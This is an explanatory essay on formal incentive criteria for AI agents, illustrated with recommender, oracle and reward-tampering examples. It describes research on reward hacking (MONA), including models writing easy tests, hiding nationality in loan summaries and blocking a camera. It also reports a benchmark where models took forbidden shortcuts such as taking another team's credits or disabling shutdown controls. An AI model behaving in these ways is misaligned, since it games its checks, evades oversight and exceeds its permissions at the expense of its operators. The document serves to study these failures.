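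The test also requires knowing the university's objective, which an outsider may be unable to discover. Everitt and colleagues note a similar difficulty in judging which causal paths are fair. They see an advantage for machine learning, where the designers know the objective they are training the system to pursue. That advantage is smaller if, as in the code-labelling example, the system can learn a different objective from the one its designers chose.

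## Wanting to influence: how well value of control captures it

An opponent's resignation has positive value of control for a chess program, even if the program cannot bring it about. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that value of control therefore overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

An agent can want something it has no way to get, like the pilot whose sensors are broken. Everitt and colleagues had already accepted in 2019 that the value of controlling a variable need not predict what an agent does. They chose the name "intervention incentive" because it suggests a change from outside the model, and thought "control incentive" should apply only to variables that the agent's decision can affect.

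Still, the objection shows that "wanting to influence" a variable can mean either that an agent would welcome influence over it or that the agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on it. Value of control is about the first meaning, but predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing whether the second applies.

### When the model understates an agent's reach

Taken literally, a diagram implies that the agent cannot affect a variable that does not descend from its decision. But diagrams are often approximations, and Everitt and colleagues anticipated the feasibility objection, noting that an agent may have more influence than the designer assumed. In Super Mario World, for example, the right sequence of button presses makes the console run arbitrary code. A learning system could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward function and collect a high reward without finishing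 the game.

A designer who thinks that the buttons only move Mario would draw no path from the system's decision to the reward function. The reward function would still have positive value of control in that diagram, because changing it could give the system more reward. Designers can therefore use value of control to spot a possible problem before anyone knows how the system could cause it.

The warning is not very selective, however. A system that would gain from a different reward function might also gain from weaker gravity, in which case both variables have positive value of control. The analyst has to judge which of these variables the system could influence.

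### Isolating the effect through one variable

To find out whether an agent would use its decision to influence X, we need to isolate the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X. Carey and colleagues do this with a nested counterfactual. X_d is the value X would have had if the decision had been d, and U_{X_d} is the total utility when X takes that value while everything else that depends on the decision responds to the actual decision.

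There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are observations pa that can occur and an alternative decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Both expectations assume the agent follows the optimal policy in question. The 2020 paper called this a "control incentive". The 2021 paper renamed it an "instrumental control incentive", and its definition does not specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or every d.

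Both papers apply the definition to a system that chooses social media posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. Carey and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's concern that such a system would change people in ways that make them more predictable. They give no numbers, so suppose that users start out calm, that calm posts leave them calm, and that polarising posts agitate them. The expected numbers of clicks are:

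| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 3 |
| Polarising posts | 4 | 9 |

The system gets 9 clicks from polarising posts and 5 from calm ones. If the user saw the polarising posts but held the opinion that calm posts would have produced, they would click only 4 times. Since 4 differs from 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. The change of opinion adds 5 clicks, while the direct effect of the posts reduces clicks by 1, so polarising posts get more clicks than calm ones only because they change the user's opinion.

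### The criterion for instrumental control

A graph with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

To prove soundness, suppose there is no directed path from D through X to utility. Then either D has no directed path to X, so X_d always equals X, or X has no directed path to utility, so changing X doesn't change utility. Either way, U_{X_d} equals U and there is no incentive.

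To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let D be 0 or 1, and copy its value along the path to utility, as in the completeness proof for value of control. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under D = 0, utility would be 0. This model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X.

Unlike the criterion for value of control, this criterion does not require the minimal reduction. A directed path that starts at D can't return to D, so it never uses an information link. If a variable X other than D meets this criterion, the part of the path from X to utility survives in the minimal reduction, so X also meets the criterion for value of control.

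This relationship does not hold in every model. In the clicks example, controlling the user's opinion is worth nothing, because the system already gets 9 clicks, the highest number in the table. The same is true of the copying model above. Value of control measures how much an agent would gain from influence it doesn't already have, so it can be zero because the agent already has all the influence it could use.

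### Rewarding predicted clicks

The full diagram of the recommender also includes the user's original opinions and the system's model of them, which it sees before choosing posts. Everitt and colleagues compare this design with one that rewards the system for predicted clicks. The prediction depends on the posts and on a model of the user's original opinions, but not on how the posts change those opinions. The two designs admit different incentives:

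| Variable | True clicks: value of control | True clicks: instrumental control | Predicted clicks: value of control | Predicted clicks: instrumental control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model of opinions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | no | no |
| Clicks or predicted clicks, whichever is the reward | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under the first design, value of control doesn't distinguish the opinions that the posts can change from the original opinions, which they can't change. Under the second, influenced opinions no longer affect the reward, so neither criterion allows an incentive on them. In the numerical example, accurate predictions for a calm user would be 5 clicks for calm posts and 4 for polarising ones, so the system would choose calm posts.

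This depends on how engineers build the prediction. If they train it on data from people who have already read many polarising posts, it might predict 9 clicks for polarising posts and 3 for calm ones. The system would then choose polarising posts, even though this user's influenced opinion has no effect on its reward. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. They suggest learning the prediction from users who each saw only one post.

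The model of opinions still has positive value of control in the new design, since a system that could tamper with it could raise its predicted clicks. The criterion for instrumental control rules out an incentive to tamper only because the diagram has no arrow from the posts to the model. If engineers kept updating the model from users' latest clicks, the diagram would need a path from posts through influenced opinions to the model, and the incentive to influence opinions could return.

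### Incentive without ability

A question-answering system can also change what it is supposed to predict. Everitt and colleagues describe a respected system whose prediction that a company will go bankrupt makes investors lose confidence, which causes the company to fail. Suppose the company has a 0.2 chance of failing if the system predicts survival or if nobody reads its answer, and a 0.95 chance if people read a prediction of bankruptcy. The system scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does best by predicting bankruptcy, which gives an expected score of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for predicting survival.

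In 2017, Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. After asking the question, the operators toss a biased coin. On heads (read mode), they read the answer but give the system a reward of 0 whatever happens. On tails (reward mode), nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened.

| | Ordinary system | Read mode | Reward mode |
|---|---|---|---|
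| Can the answer affect the company? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the company's fate affect the reward? | yes | no | yes |
| Best expected score | 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value of controlling the company's fate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on its fate? | yes | no | no |

An instrumental control incentive is present only in the ordinary system, which can influence the company and has something to gain from doing so. In read mode, the system can influence the company but has nothing to gain from it, and in reward mode, it would gain from influence but has none.

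The value of control is four times as high in reward mode as in the ordinary system, because the ordinary system can already make its own prediction come true most of the time. Ranking these designs by value of control would therefore make the ordinary system, which is the dangerous one, look safer than reward mode.

The two modes need separate diagrams. If we combined them into one diagram with the coin as a chance node, the graph would contain the path answer → company → reward and would admit an instrumental control incentive. The procedure has no such incentive, because in each mode one of the two arrows has no effect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that influence diagrams are poorly suited to problems where one variable's outcome changes how the others are connected.

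### Side effects, costs and intentions

An instrumental control incentive comes closer than value of control to the idea that an agent acts in order to influence something, but four versions of the clicks example show that differences remain. In each version, calm posts get 5 clicks, polarising posts agitate the user, and the system does best with polarising posts. Calm posts never do better with an agitated user than with a calm one.

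| Role of agitation | Polarising posts, calm user | Polarising posts, agitated user | Effect through opinion | Value of controlling opinion | Best posts if users always stayed calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the choice | 4 | 9 | +5 | 0 | calm |
| Bonus | 6 | 9 | +3 | 0 | polarising |
| Cost | 9 | 6 | −3 | 3 | polarising |
| Side effect | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | polarising |

In the last version, agitation has no effect on clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects, even when every optimal policy produces them. The exclusion fits the everyday idea of wanting, since the system gains nothing from agitating people. But the user ends up just as agitated as in the other versions, so the absence of the incentive doesn't prove that a system is harmless.

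When agitation lowers utility, the system would do better if users stayed calm, but there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, in either direction. Value of control is more informative here, since it is 3 and the best new rule keeps the user calm. Checking whether the effect through X raises or lowers utility would distinguish this case from the first two. With more than two possible decisions, though, the answer may depend on which alternative we compare with the actual choice.

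The first two versions differ in whether agitation explains the system's choice. If users always stayed calm, the system would switch to calm posts in the first version but keep the polarising ones in the second, where agitation is only a bonus. Many people would say only the first system intends to agitate its users. Neither value of control nor the instrumental control incentive distinguishes the two.

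Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a notion of intention in 2015 that addresses this difference. Everitt and colleagues describe it as a test that hypothetically deletes nodes from an influence diagram and picks out only those that determine the optimal policy. They consider it more refined than their own concept, but object that the definition is not properly formalized and may not apply to every diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and Ward and colleagues (2024) have since formally defined intention.

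Deleting one node at a time would not be enough. Suppose polarising posts get 4 clicks by themselves, another 5 by agitating the user, and another 5 by attracting the user's friends. If one of these effects is removed, they still get 9 clicks and beat calm posts. If both are removed, they get only 4. Under a test that removed one effect at a time, the system would count as intending neither, much as each of the tracker's two identical messages seemed worthless while the other was available.

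### Agents that do not reason causally

All these concepts assume that an agent evaluates a decision by its effects. Everitt and colleagues note that influence diagrams effectively assume causal decision theory, because no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes. An agent could instead treat its own choice as evidence about things it can't affect.

Suppose a reliable predictor studied an agent yesterday and paid $10 into the agent's account if she expected it to choose 0 today, and nothing otherwise. Choosing 1 adds $1 whatever the balance. An agent that reasons causally chooses 1, because its choice can't change yesterday's payment. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of her prediction expects about $10 if it chooses 0 and about $1 if it chooses 1, so it chooses 0.

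The diagram has no path from today's decision to yesterday's payment, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the payment. This is correct for the first agent, but the second chooses 0 for the sake of the payment, and someone relying on the criterion would fail to predict that. Everitt and colleagues suggest that agents like the second may need a different theory of incentives.

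### A training method that removes the path

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the criterion for instrumental control to analyse a training method and then tested the method. They studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as taking an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to pass.

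Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the sum of current and future rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to.

In the diagram for one action under ordinary training, directed paths run from the action through every later state to the later rewards, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each of those states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues state that the agent "has" all these incentives, but the criterion shows only that the graph admits them. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for that action, so the criterion rules out these incentives. The action can still affect the approval, so the system may have an incentive to mislead the overseer about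 its plan.

They compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led to tests that were easy to pass. It earned more reward than MONA but produced worse programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.
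- **Loan applications.** The same model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
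- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera saw a box go in. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The MONA agent did not.

In another experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues restored the path by basing the approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary. An early action could then affect its own approval through a later outcome, and the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. The hack disappeared when training cut the path and returned when the approval reconnected it, as one would expect if the criterion identifies the relevant structure.

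These experiments can't show whether the instrumental control incentive predicts behaviour better than value of control does. Under MONA, later states have no directed path to the action's utility nodes, so they meet neither criterion. A test to distinguish the two would need a variable that affects utility but that the system can't influence, like the company's fate in reward mode.

Farquhar and colleagues also caution that removing the incentive may not eliminate the behaviour. An action that earns a high immediate reward may happen to set up a later hack, which is another example of a side effect. A model may also pursue hacks because of a character it acquired in other training.

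### Useful and useless versions of the same action

The MONA experiments compare training methods, whereas *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varies the situation that already trained models face. It tests ten language models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services are about to run out of credits, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the shortcut is to disable the controls that would shut down a training run.

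Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Four of the variants, with 210 runs each, are the most relevant to the criteria. The counts for the two permitted variants follow from the reported percentage differences.

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help? | Is the official route open? | Runs with the shortcut |
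|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | yes | yes | 17 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 37 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two permitted variants, where use of the shortcut fell from 17 runs to 1 when it no longer helped with the task. In a diagram with task success as the utility node, this change removes the path from the result of the shortcut to utility, so there is no incentive under either criterion. The models' behaviour is consistent with this, but again doesn't favour one criterion over the other. The comparison also rests on only 18 cases. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the benchmark's 86 positive cases, and three of the tasks account for 73.

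The two variants that prohibited the shortcut show that the size of the value of control matters, and the graph does not determine that size. Both variants have a path from the shortcut to task success. When the official route was open, models almost always completed the task, so the shortcut could add little. When that route was blocked, the shortcut could determine whether the task succeeded, and its use rose from 4 runs to 37.

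The models still did not take the shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs. When the official route was blocked in the cloud services task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A diagram whose only utility node is task success would admit an incentive to take the credits for both models.

GPT-5.5's behaviour would make sense if its utility also included respecting the spending rules, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that their benchmark measures models' behaviour, not their goals. Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut, whereas we would expect more violations if they were simply trading off success against the rules.
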